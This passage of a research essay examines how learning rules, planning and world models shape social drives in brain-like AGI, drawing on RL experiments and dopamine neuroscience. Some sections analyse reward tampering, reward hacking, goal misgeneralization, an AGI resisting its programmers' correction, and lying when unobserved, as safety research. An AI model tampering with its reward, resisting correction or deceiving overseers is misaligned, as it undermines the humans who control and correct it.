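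These permanent differences arise only if something changes the agent's actions between choice and execution. Otherwise all the rules lead to the same best policy. Nothing changes the agents' actions in this way in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing task, so swapping one rule for another should not change what a fully trained agent does there.

People would sometimes stop or correct a brain-like AGI, though. Two AGIs with the same drive to keep people fed but different learning rules might therefore differ in whether they let anyone interrupt them, and the food-sharing task could not show this difference. But an AGI that planned with a world model might foresee interruptions whatever its learning rule.

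### Rules that make tampering pay

An agent with a social drive might satisfy it by interfering with the signal the drive depends on, for example by making a hungry partner look content. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a 3D world for studying this problem, in which the agent's task is to collect apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor encodes the feedback the agent learns from, so it can change that feedback by moving a block.

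In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents to collect apples in a simulation. A standard reinforcement learner tampered with its rewards in 78 per cent of episodes and earned an average of 1.0 point from apples, compared with 14.8 for an agent that learned from rewards it could not alter. Other agents learned from a simulated supervisor's approval of each action and tried to maximise only the next piece of feedback. They tampered far less, but they differed from the standard learner in both feedback and time horizon, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the learning rule.

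Comparisons among the approval agents are cleaner. With the same feedback and horizon, an agent using Q-learning tampered in 26 per cent of episodes, and one using policy gradients (the family that includes PPO) tampered in 18 per cent. Uesato and colleagues then added decoupling, in which the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step, carries out one and receives feedback on the other. Tampering fell to 12 per cent with Q-learning and 6 per cent with policy gradients. The agent that could not alter its rewards also disturbed the blocks in 6 per cent of episodes, so the remaining cases may be accidents.

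Decoupling works because of how it assigns credit. Suppose that moving a block adds a bonus $c$ to whatever feedback comes next. An ordinary learner credits the bonus to the action that moved the block, and so becomes more likely to repeat it. A decoupled learner credits it to the other action, $k$, which had nothing to do with the block. In the policy-gradient version, the effect of the bonus then averages out to zero:

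$$\mathbb{E}\left[c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right] = 0$$

For decoupled Q-learning, Uesato and colleagues proved that the agent's estimates converge on the supervisor's true ranking of actions, as long as tampering changes the feedback on all actions equally. This difference should therefore persist however long the agent trains. The details of the algorithm matter, because leaving out one correction factor raised tampering from 12 to 19 per cent with the same feedback, though these percentages come from only two training runs per agent.

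An AGI rewarded by signs of human happiness would have the same incentive to tamper with its reward as the standard agent. Rewards seem to strengthen whatever an animal has just done, so animals learn more like the standard agent than like a decoupled one. If the AGI used exactly the brain's learning rule, it would presumably have a reason to tamper, though engineers might be able to change that rule.

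*MONA* (2025) also has the agent look only one step ahead. It trains the agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Rewards that arrive later do not strengthen earlier actions, so the agent has no reason to learn the first steps of a long scheme that the overseer doesn't understand. It can still exploit a flaw that yields reward in a single step. Because the overseer's estimate is an extra reward, this method changes the drive as well as the learning rule.

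Changing the learning rule does not help an agent that never tries the better behaviour. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models in text versions of the 2017 gridworlds using GRPO, which runs several attempts at the same task and strengthens what the model did in the better ones. In the boat race, two models ended with about 22 points of visible reward and a hidden score near 0, while completing laps would have given a hidden score of about 50.

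GRPO may have failed because it judges whole attempts and so can't tell which steps were good. Çağatan and Zhao therefore tried GiGPO, a similar algorithm that also compares individual steps. The result was the same in the world with the absent supervisor. The models found the short cut almost at once and never discovered the safe path, so GiGPO had no examples of the safe path to compare with the short cut. The two algorithms are closely related, so the experiment is weak evidence about rules as different as PPO and the brain's. But it suggests that agents with different rules can fail in the same way if they explore too little.

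### Cooperation without any concern for others

Economists have compared learning rules in a setting closer to social behaviour. Two simulated sellers repeatedly set prices, and each learns from its own profit. In the simplest version, buyers choose the cheaper seller, and total sales are $1-p$ at price $p$. If production costs nothing, sellers that both charge 0.5 earn 0.125 each. A seller that slightly undercuts the other takes the whole market and earns almost 0.25. Competition should therefore drive the price down to cost. This is the Nash equilibrium, where neither seller can gain by changing its price alone.

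Whether simulated sellers compete or keep prices high depends partly on their learning algorithm. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) found that, among agents with the same reward, table-based Q-learning tended to keep prices high, while PPO and DQN generally settled closer to the Nash equilibrium. Pairing PPO with DQN made high prices even less likely.

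Other studies complicate this ranking. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also found less collusion with on-policy algorithms and attributed this to how those algorithms explore. But in one of its three market models, every deep reinforcement learning algorithm colluded. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that in some runs, deep reinforcement learners learned to collude faster than Q-learning did. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, reports that collusion in one set of experiments depended on whether Q-learning used synchronous updates. These results are stronger evidence that the choice of algorithm matters than they are for any particular ranking of algorithms.

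The high prices can also look more like a stable agreement than they are. When one seller is forced to cut its price, the other cuts its price too, and then both return to the old level. Some economists read this as punishment followed by forgiveness. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) tested that reading by switching learning off and pairing trained sellers with partners from other training runs. Coordination fell by 80 per cent, because the sellers had largely adapted to one partner rather than learned a general way of cooperating. Similarly, a simulated agent that treats its training partner well might not treat other partners well.

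Mathematical analysis makes it clearer which differences in behaviour last. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied learners that can give up a payoff $c$ to give another a larger benefit $b$. They proved that a pattern of behaviour is stable if each agent's prescribed action is strictly its best one in every situation, given what the others do. This condition applies to both Q-learning and actor–critic learning, so a pattern that meets it can last under either algorithm.

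But an algorithm can also get stuck in a pattern that fails the test. In a single encounter, a selfish agent always does better by refusing to help. Yet Geng and colleagues found that Q-learners that start out optimistic can settle into helping most of the time, provided that

$$\varepsilon < 1 - \sqrt{c/b}$$

If the benefit is four times the cost, this cooperation occurs at any exploration rate below one half. The agents explore too little to correct their biased estimates, and they stop cooperating when they explore more. A researcher who saw this cooperation in a simulation might mistake it for concern for others. Yoshida and Man's result does not have this problem, because their uncoupled agents rarely shared.

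Geng and colleagues find that when the same two agents meet repeatedly, two cooperative patterns can be stable side by side, and they respond very differently to a betrayal. Under "grim trigger", an agent cooperates until its partner defects once and then never cooperates again. Under "win-stay, lose-shift", both agents defect for one round after a betrayal and then resume cooperation. If the benefit of cooperation is three times its cost, grim trigger requires a discount factor above 1/3 to be stable, and win-stay, lose-shift requires one above 1/2. Grim trigger becomes unstable when agents give future rewards a lot of weight and rarely explore, while the simulated agents reliably learned win-stay, lose-shift.

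Mutual defection is stable too, so where the agents end up depends on the path their learning takes. In these simulations, agents escaped defection faster when each update used a smaller sample of experience, because the updates were noisier. Differences in learning rates can have a similar effect. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that pairs of selfish learners that follow the gradient of their own payoff typically end in mutual defection, but a population whose members learn at different speeds can reach generous cooperation. Longer training would not necessarily erase such differences in behaviour, because each group may already be in a stable state.

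### What dopamine signals

The best-known theory of the brain's learning rule starts from the same quantity that appears in the square brackets of Q-learning and Sarsa. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed that cells releasing the chemical dopamine signal a reward-prediction error:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The error is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. A monkey's dopamine cells fire when it gets juice without warning. Once the monkey has learned that a light predicts the juice, the cells fire at the light instead. If the juice then doesn't arrive, their activity dips.

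The formula doesn't determine whether the brain is more like Sarsa or Q-learning. *Midbrain dopamine neurons encode decisions for future action* (Morris et al., 2006) found that dopamine activity in monkeys reflected the value of the option they were about to choose, as in Sarsa. Roesch, Calu and Schoenbaum (2007) found that in rats it reflected the value of the better option even when the rat went on to choose the worse one, as in Q-learning. The tasks and species differed, so a brain-like AGI might resemble either.

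A more recent version of the theory replaces the single prediction with many. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, analysed recordings from mice that received drops of varying size. A medium drop made some dopamine cells fire more and others less, as if some expected little and others a lot. In the model, each cell learns at one rate from good surprises and at another from bad ones:

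$$V_i \leftarrow V_i + \begin{cases} \alpha_i^{+}\,\delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i > 0 \\ \alpha_i^{-}\,\delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose one partner always gives 5 and another gives 0 or 10 with equal chance. Every cell's prediction for the steady partner converges to 5. For the erratic partner, a cell's prediction settles on average at $10\,\alpha^{+}/(\alpha^{+}+\alpha^{-})$, where $\alpha^{+}$ and $\alpha^{-}$ are its learning rates for good and bad surprises. A cell that learns three times as fast from bad surprises predicts 2.5, and one with the opposite bias predicts 7.5. Together the cells represent the spread of outcomes as well as the average, and their predictions for the two partners still differ however long learning continues.

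Learning a distribution of returns, rather than just their average, changes behaviour only if the agent uses the spread to choose actions. Rainbow learns such a distribution but picks the action with the highest average return. A brain-like AGI that gave more weight to its pessimistic predictions would presumably favour steady partners over erratic ones who were equally generous on average.

Such pessimism might also make the agent reluctant to help, but the food-sharing task suggests that the bias would have to be large. When a well-fed coupled agent passes food to a hungry partner, it gains about $1.45\beta$ nine times out of ten. One time in ten, it runs low itself and loses about $1.45\beta$. If only the immediate reward counts, the agent will still favour helping as long as it learns less than nine times as fast from bad surprises as from good ones. This threshold is calculated from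 Yoshida and Man's reward and has not been tested in an experiment.

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, challenged the whole prediction-error theory. They argue that when something important happens, the brain looks back and works out what tends to come before it. In simplified form, the link from a cue to a reward depends on how much more often the cue precedes the reward than one would expect from how common it is:

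$$P(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward}) - P(\text{cue})$$

In one of their tests, mice received sugar water at random times with no cue. Their dopamine response to it grew with experience, which the standard theory does not predict. Burke and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later found that mice given rewards a tenth as often needed about a tenth as many rewards to learn what a cue meant.

Defenders of the prediction-error theory have answered with experiments. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, taught mice that an odour predicted water. Extra water between trials weakened the response to the odour, but when a second odour signalled the extra water, the response to the first did not weaken. A prediction-error model with a good representation of the situation reproduced both results, and the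 backward-looking model did not. The dispute is therefore about both how the brain represents situations and which rule updates its predictions.

An AGI might assign blame differently under the two theories. Suppose a colleague, Ann, attends half of an AGI's meetings, including every one where something goes wrong. The backward-looking formula gives Ann a score of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Other people are present at all the meetings, so "a person is here" scores $1 - 1 = 0$. The AGI would therefore blame Ann rather than people in general. A prediction-error learner could reach the same conclusion, but it would need experience of good meetings without Ann, and its speed would depend on how it represented people. Burke's finding also suggests that an AGI might learn more per meeting from someone it rarely met. These are guesses extrapolated from mice drinking sugar water to social life.

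Some dopamine signals may not be about reward. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found that dopamine in one part of the mouse brain reflects how unexpected an action is in a given situation. They propose that this signal strengthens actions the animal often repeats, regardless of reward. PPO has no such mechanism. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's basic agent soon stopped going to the green square when its carer left, but an agent that also had a habit system might have continued for longer. A brain-like AGI could likewise keep helping people out of habit, or keep up a harmful habit, after the behaviour had stopped being rewarding.

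### Whether one betrayal spreads

A prediction error shows that something went wrong but not which of a network's connections to change. Nearly all deep learning, including PPO, solves this problem with backpropagation. The network makes a prediction and measures its error $L$. It then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much a small change in each connection $w$ would alter the error, and adjusts the connection accordingly:

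$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Neuroscientists doubt that the brain does exactly this, partly because it would need a way to send precise errors backwards through its connections.

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative to backpropagation called prospective configuration. The network first lets its activity settle into a pattern that fits what happened, then changes its connections to produce that pattern. The paper gives the example of a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. One day its ears are injured and it hears nothing. Backpropagation weakens the link between the sight of the river and both expectations, so the bear also expects less salmon, although it could still smell the fish.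 Prospective configuration largely avoids this interference.

The same arithmetic applies to trust. In a tiny example network, the sight of a team activates one inner unit, which predicts whether Ann and Ben will each help. All three connections have strength 1, so the network predicts help from both at full strength. Then Ann refuses and Ben helps as usual.

With a step size of 0.2, backpropagation reduces two connections to 0.8, the one into the shared unit and the one from it to Ann. Expected help from Ann falls to $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, and expected help from Ben falls to 0.8, although Ben did nothing wrong.

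Under prospective configuration, the shared unit's activity $h$ first settles where it best fits its input and both outcomes, by minimising

$$E(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}(h-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0-h)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-h)^2$$

The minimum is at $h = 2/3$. The connections then change to match, and the one to Ben strengthens to compensate for the shared unit's weaker activity. With a step size of 0.5, which lowers trust in Ann by about as much as before, expected help from Ann falls to 0.65, while expected help from Ben falls only to 0.93.

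This protection depends on seeing Ben behave well at the time. If Ben is absent, the last term drops out and $h$ settles at 1/2. Expected help from Ann falls to 0.66 and from Ben to 0.75, which is lower than under backpropagation. So even in this toy network, neither rule always limits distrust to the person who caused it.

How the agent represents people matters at least as much as the learning rule. An agent with a separate table entry for each person would not trust Ben less after someone else betrayed it, whichever of these rules it used, but it would also learn nothing about Ben from years of kindness by others. An AGI that represented all humans with a few shared features could become wary of everyone after one betrayal.

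Song and colleagues tested their rule on image classification and simple control tasks. The rule caused less interference than backpropagation and learned faster when the network saw one example at a time, had little data, or had to keep learning as the task changed. Animals learn under similar conditions. The rule also reproduced some findings about human and animal learning that backpropagation did not. However, nobody has shown that the cortex learns this way, and these experiments did not include social drives.

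Faster learning would change how an agent reacts to betrayal. Yoshida and Man's agents trained for 25,000 steps in the food-sharing task, so one bad experience could hardly change their behaviour. But a person can stop trusting a friend after a single lie, and a brain-like AGI presumably could too, so its treatment of people would depend more on rare events than the simulations suggest.

An AGI could stop trusting someone and still care about them. In Yoshida and Man's reward, experience can't change the weight on the partner's need, so an AGI with that reward would still gain from feeding Ann after she had betrayed it. It might also decide that Ann was unreliable and stop giving her any say in when she ate.

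## Whether world models and planning change what a drive produces

Sarsa, Q-learning and backpropagation all change an agent's values after something has happened to it. An agent with a world model can also change its behaviour in advance, by predicting what an action would now lead to. Rats sometimes seem to do this.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, tested 12 rats that had never been short of salt. A lever slid out of the cage wall while a sound played, then a tube squirted water three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever came before a squirt of sugar water, and neither liquid followed a third. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

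After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt water, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that create a strong appetite for salt. The next day they presented the lever without salt water. The rats approached it on its first appearance, sniffed and nibbled it within seconds, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before. Once their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the very salty water again.

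The rats could not have learned this from enjoying the salt water. Until that first test, they had only ever found it disgusting.

### A stored value and a recomputed one

A small calculation shows why this is hard for a learner that relies on stored values. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as the fall in an animal's need, much as Yoshida and Man do. Let $h$ be the rat's salt level, with the set point at 0, and let need be $h^2$, one of the forms their theory allows. A squirt that adds $K$ units of salt then gives a reward of

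$$r = h^2 - (h+K)^2$$

Suppose a squirt adds 2 units. A rat at its set point gets a reward of $0 - 4 = -4$. A rat 5 units short gets $25 - 9 = 16$.

A simple model-free learner stores one value for the lever and moves it a tenth of the way towards each reward. After 50 squirts at the set point, the stored value is −3.98. The injection changes the rat's salt level but not the stored value, so the learner still avoids the lever. If the squirts resumed while the rat was 5 units short of salt, the value would turn positive only after the third squirt. In the real test no salt water came, so the value could only rise towards zero.

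The learner could take its salt level as an input, as Yoshida and Man's agents do with energy. That would help only if its network generalized correctly to a level it had never experienced.

A planner can do better if it has access to its current salt deficit of 5 units and its world model predicts that 2 units of salt will follow the lever. It puts those numbers into the formula, gets 16 and approaches the lever.

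But besides a world model, the planner needs a way to apply the reward formula to an outcome it has only imagined. MuZero can't do this, because it learns to predict rewards from the rewards it has received. All its experience of the lever would come from times when it had enough salt, so it might well predict −4 again.

### How the rats might do it

In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Byrnes wrote that he didn't think any standard machine-learning algorithm could do what the rats did. He proposed that the innate part of the brain detects when the learned part is expecting the taste of salt, and rewards that expectation if the body is short of salt. He later made an exception for planners that can apply their true reward function to imagined outcomes, as AlphaZero can. He doubted that brains work this way, because an animal's reward depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors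 and several brain regions, and he couldn't see how a brain would compute all that for an imagined outcome.

Existing algorithms come closer to making the calculation above than Byrnes first suggested. Keramati and Gutkin describe a model-based agent that predicts how an outcome will taste and estimates how much it would relieve the agent's current need. That agent could make the calculation, although they did not simulate the salt experiment.

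Robinson and Berridge favour a simpler model, from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). It adds $\log \kappa$ to the reward the animal has learned to expect, where $\kappa$ is 1 in the body's usual state and grows with salt appetite. An expected reward of −4 turns positive once $\kappa$ exceeds about 55. But the rats' behaviour changed only towards the salt lever. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (2014), Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats must have learned what each lever predicted, not merely how good or bad it was.

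Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, reproduced the sudden change without any planning. Their agent learns a separate value $V_i$ for each type of reward, such as food, water or salt, and weights it by the current need $m_i$:

$$V(s) = \sum_i m_i V_i(s)$$

If the lever predicts 2 units of salt, a weight of −2 gives it a value of −4, and a weight of 8 gives it a value of 16. The weights depend on the state of the body, so the lever's value changes as soon as that state does. The evidence that brains do this is limited. Some dopamine cells responded more to signs of food and others more to signs of juice, but Millidge and colleagues had only 19 cells from one monkey.

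Byrnes has since deprecated his 2020 post. Its replacement, *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), compares the salt result with one that seems to contradict it. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine taught hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they did not favour the lever unless they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty. A planner that could recompute its rewards would have favoured the lever without that experience.

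An earlier salt experiment by Dickinson and a colleague is stronger evidence against planning. In Byrnes's simplified account, one group of rats had a lever that opened a door to salt water. For the other group, the lever opened a door to plain water, and the salt-water door opened by itself. The lever was then disconnected. When the rats first became short of salt, both groups pressed it equally often. If the rats had been planning, the group whose lever had opened the salt-water door would have pressed it more.

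Byrnes explains these results by distinguishing the value function, which can look far ahead, from narrow predictions about the body, such as "salt is about to arrive". Innate circuits combine the narrow predictions with the body's needs. He thinks that in rats these predictions fade when the outcome is more than a few seconds or steps away. Robinson and Berridge's salt water arrived at the instant the lever withdrew, so the prediction of salt was strong. To get sugar water, a rat had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. Balleine also found that rats that had learned to press a food lever while hungry kept pressing it when full, but did not then open the flap.

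Byrnes also allows that ordinary generalisation from experience could explain the salt result. The rats may occasionally have been slightly short of salt, and their feed may have tasted slightly salty.

If his main account is right, a rat can know what is coming and have circuits that track what its body needs, yet fail to connect the two. A world model changes what a drive produces only if the drive can use it.

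The same could happen with a social drive. Suppose an agent gets reward for reducing its partner's need, but has only met well-fed partners, who feel worse if they eat more. An agent that relies on stored values will have learned not to offer food. When it first meets a hungry partner, it will still not offer any, while an agent that can recompute the reward will do so at once. After meeting enough hungry partners, both will offer food. Planning would change the agent's first response more than its eventual behaviour, but the first response matters most if the partner might die.

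### What a planner consults

Few planners can follow a plan to its end. Most predict a limited number of steps, $n$, and let the value function estimate the rest:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k\, \hat r_{t+k+1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward. If rewards are steady, a planner that looks 15 steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99 gets about 86 per cent of a plan's score from its value function. Its long-term choices therefore depend mostly on that learned function.

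The planner can't evaluate a plan with the reward function itself, because that function responds to what happens, and the plan hasn't happened yet. A chess program can apply the rules of chess to an imagined position, but nobody can write such rules for predicting how a friend will feel in ten years. Even an AGI that could run a copy of its own reward code would have to predict the inputs to that code.

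Experience normally keeps the value function close to the rewards that follow, but the two can differ in a new situation. Byrnes thinks the clearest examples come from people. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he again uses the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug even though the reward function would favour taking it. Because the person never takes the drug, the reward never changes the value assigned to it.

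Suppose the person gives the idea of taking the drug a value of −3, and the drug would yield a reward of 10. If each experience moves the value three tenths of the way towards the reward, one dose is enough to reverse the person's preference:

$$-3 + 0.3 \times \left(10 - (-3)\right) = 0.9$$

Someone who always refuses stays at −3. An agent that tries the drug at random one time in a hundred has a 63 per cent chance of taking it at least once in a hundred opportunities. If it does, it will want more.

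Two agents with the same reward function and learning rule can behave in opposite ways if only one of them plans. PPO agents explore by acting partly at random, and tend to stumble on whatever their reward function favours, as Metoyer's agents did with the free reset. A planner might foresee such an option and either refuse it or take it much sooner. Its choice would depend on the values it had already formed, which we can't learn by studying an agent without foresight.

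The drug example is weaker than it looks. Addiction damages people's health, finances and friendships, so a person who refuses the drug may be estimating the long-run return correctly. The value function would then differ only from the immediate reward, as it should. A better example would be someone who refused a drug they expected to bring lasting pleasure and no harm.

A gap between value and reward can also harm people. Suppose an AGI has a drive to keep people fed, and in training the people who stayed at home were usually well fed. The AGI might come to value keeping people at home. This would be goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues, in a new situation, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The reward function would correct the mistake only after the AGI had acted on it, for example by locking people in their homes.

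### Whether a planner would alter its own reward

An AGI that understood its own code could edit its reward function to suit its values, as Byrnes thinks addicts do when they take medicine to reduce their cravings. It could instead set its reward as high as possible.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Tom Everitt and colleagues found that this choice depends on how the planner scores the future. Suppose an AGI gets 1 point for each person it feeds, and can feed ten people a day for 100 days. It could instead spend the first day rewriting its reward function to give it 100 points a day whatever happens, after which it would have no reason to feed anyone.

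| Plan | Total of future reward signals | Score by the present reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Feed ten people a day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rewrite the reward function | 9,900 | 0 |

If an agent is rewarded for feeding people and can rewrite its reward function, it will do so if it plans to maximise future reward signals. If it instead judges possible futures by its present reward function, it will keep feeding people, because that function assigns no value to a future with high reward signals and hungry people.

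An AGI that judges plans by its present function has no motive to tamper, but it can have a motive to resist correction. Suppose the programmers intend to switch the AGI to repairing roofs after 50 days, and it could spend one day preventing this. Accepting the switch is worth 500 points by its present function, and preventing it is worth 990. Everitt and colleagues also describe a planner that scores plans as though it would keep its present goal whatever the programmers did. It would count 1,000 points for leaving the programmers alone and 990 for interfering, so it would not interfere.

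Neither design protects the information that the reward function receives. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) simulated salt-deprived rats with agents that judged a drink by its taste. Like real rats, the agents valued lithium chloride as much as ordinary salt, although lithium does not replace the missing sodium. An AGI rewarded for contented faces could likewise fake the faces without changing its reward function.

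A brain-like AGI of the kind Byrnes describes would score plans with a value function learned from reward signals, rather than purely by future reward signals or purely by its present reward function. Until it had rewritten its reward once, it would have no experience of doing so and might reject the idea, as most people reject heroin. Afterwards, the new signals would teach it to value the rewriting. A model-free agent gives little evidence about that first attempt, because it can tamper with its reward only by stumbling on a way to do it.

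### Rewards set off by thoughts

In all these examples, the reward depends on what happens to the agent or to other people. Byrnes argues that human social rewards also depend on what a person is thinking. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he describes someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment. The realisation is rewarding even though nothing outside the person's head has changed. Similarly, a friend's suffering hurts when we learn of it, even if the friend is far away.

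He explains the mechanism using fear of spiders as an example. The genome can build a circuit that detects a big spider in view, but not one that detects "there is probably a spider behind the sofa", because that is a learned belief. The two situations have a lot in common, so a person who fears visible spiders will at first fear a hidden one too.

If only the value function generalises, fear of the hidden spider should fade. Suppose the value starts at −8, and each time the person thinks of the spider, the innate circuit does not fire and the value moves a fifth of the way to zero. After ten occasions it is about −0.9. The person could also get relief from a visible spider by closing their eyes.

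Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this through "generalization upstream of the reward signals". A separate learned predictor learns what thoughts about hidden and visible spiders have in common, and triggers the innate circuit for both. Thinking about a hidden spider then brings a real punishment, so the fear lasts.

This would make the world model an input to the reward function. Write $x$ for the state of the agents' bodies and $z$ for the activity of the world model:

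$$R = f(x) \quad\text{in the food-sharing task}, \qquad R = f(x, z) \quad\text{on Byrnes's account}$$

A PPO agent has no world model to supply $z$. Nothing trains its network's internal activity to represent where an absent partner is or how the partner feels. If Byrnes is right, researchers can't give such an agent a human social drive, only a different drive that leads to similar behaviour in a simple world.

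A human-like drive and the one in Yoshida and Man's coupled agents could soon lead to different behavior. Someone who feels bad when thinking about a friend's suffering can help the friend or stop thinking about it. Byrnes lists several ways to do the latter, such as looking away, seeing the friend as an enemy or as unimportant, and deciding that the friend is really fine. Yoshida and Man's agents couldn't avoid the penalty in these ways, because the simulator lowered their reward if their partner went hungry, even when they couldn't see the partner's energy. Their results may therefore overstate how reliably a human-like drive would lead to helping.

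Thought-triggered rewards might also restrain an agent that nobody is watching. Suppose the agent gains 5 points from a lie, loses 20 if caught, and is caught one time in ten. Lying then gains it $5 - 2 = 3$ points on average, so it learns to lie carefully. Byrnes thinks that people constantly imagine how they look to friends and people they admire, and find imagined approval rewarding. If the agent lost 6 points from imagining such people's disapproval, even a lie that nobody could discover would leave it 1 point worse off. However, the agent might also learn not to imagine their reactions.

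The evidence for thought-triggered rewards is suggestive at best. Most people have felt pleasure on realizing, some time later, that a remark was a compliment. When the lever linked to salt appeared, over 80 per cent of Robinson and Berridge's salt-deprived rats made the tongue and paw movements of a rat enjoying a taste, although they had not yet tasted salt while deprived. Both reactions would be expected if innate circuits respond to expectations, but neither shows that the thought itself produced a reward. In the prediction-error theory of dopamine, good news causes a burst of dopamine activity because expected future reward has risen, even if no reward arrives at that moment. Millidge and colleagues' agent also reproduces the rats' sudden approach to the lever without any thought-triggered reward.

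The spider argument also has gaps. Hidden spiders sometimes come out. If one in five does, and seeing it gives a reward of −10, an ordinary value function will settle near −2, so some fear will last without any special mechanism. Byrnes's mechanism is needed most when a thought has no later consequences, such as a thought about the suffering of strangers one will never meet. But his predictor learns from the innate circuit, so it too should unlearn a danger that never appears. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that the brainstem adjusts learning rates, which might prevent this, but he presents the theory as a sketch.

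Byrnes's account of the rats is also hard to apply to human sympathy. It relies on bodily predictions that fade within seconds, whereas sympathy for a friend abroad needs predictions that respond to remote and abstract ideas. Byrnes illustrates the fading with the story of Dickinson, who ate watermelon on holiday, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning Dickinson went looking for more watermelon and felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls. In a January 2026 update, Byrnes concedes that he had oversimplified. After gagging on the fruit, Dickinson would presumably have felt queasy at the mere idea of it, so some human predictions must extend beyond a few seconds. This correction is reasonable, but it makes rats a poorer guide to how human sympathy works.

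### What current world-model agents can test

Researchers can already use current agents to test whether a world model matters. In the Dreamer series, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, an agent learns to predict its observations and rewards, then trains an actor and a critic on imagined experience. DreamerV3 (2023) was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to do it from recordings of people playing, without practising in the game.

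Standard Dreamer learns to predict reward from past rewards, as MuZero does, so it would probably fail a version of the salt test. A programmer could instead let it apply the need formula to the energy levels it predicts. Researchers could train PPO, standard Dreamer and this modified Dreamer with partners that are never hungry, and see how each treats its first hungry partner. If only the modified Dreamer shared at once, access to that formula would explain the difference, since standard Dreamer has a world model too.

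Dreamer could also run a crude thought-triggered drive. While the partner was in view, a small predictor would learn to estimate the partner's distress from Dreamer's internal activity. Its estimate would keep affecting the reward after the partner was out of sight. This would be a small technical step, since curiosity rewards already depend on an agent's own predictions. The agent might go back to help, or it might learn to avoid whatever brought the partner to mind.

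Researchers can also study reward tampering if they put the source of the reward inside the simulated world, as Kumar, Uesato and colleagues did with their movable blocks. An agent that had learned from recordings what the blocks do could predict the effect of moving one before trying it. Testing such an agent would show whether foresight makes the first act of tampering more or less likely.

Dreamer is far from the planner Byrnes has in mind. DreamerV3 trains on imagined rollouts of about 15 steps, and when it acts, it uses its trained actor and doesn't compare plans. Its world model covers a game, with no people whose feelings it could misjudge and no code of its own to rewrite. A difference in how Dreamer and PPO treat a hungry partner would show that a world model can change what a drive produces. If they treated the partner alike, though, the reason might only be that Dreamer's rollouts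 are too short for a difference to appear.

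## Whether findings survive larger networks and longer training

Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents were tiny and trained only briefly. A brain-like AGI would presumably be vastly larger, and it would keep learning for as long as it ran. Researchers can't test anything on that scale, but they can make small agents larger or train them for longer without changing the reward or the simulated world. If a behaviour barely changes as agents grow, it might persist in even larger ones, depending on why it stayed the same.

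### Grouping at every size

Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, asked whether animals could learn to stay in groups without an innate reward for company. They put ten simulated birds in a virtual world and trained them with PPO. Each bird saw through a camera on its head and received a small penalty for moving and a bonus for curiosity. A second network predicted what the bird would see after its next action, and the bonus grew with the prediction error. The other birds were the hardest things in the virtual world to predict, so the birds learned to seek each other out.

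To measure grouping, Lee and colleagues divided the average distance between nearest neighbours by the distance expected by chance. A score of 1 means the birds are scattered at random, and a score near 0 means they are huddled together. Birds trained together in a grassy arena scored 0.40, while birds trained alone scored 1.19, which is slightly more spread out than chance.

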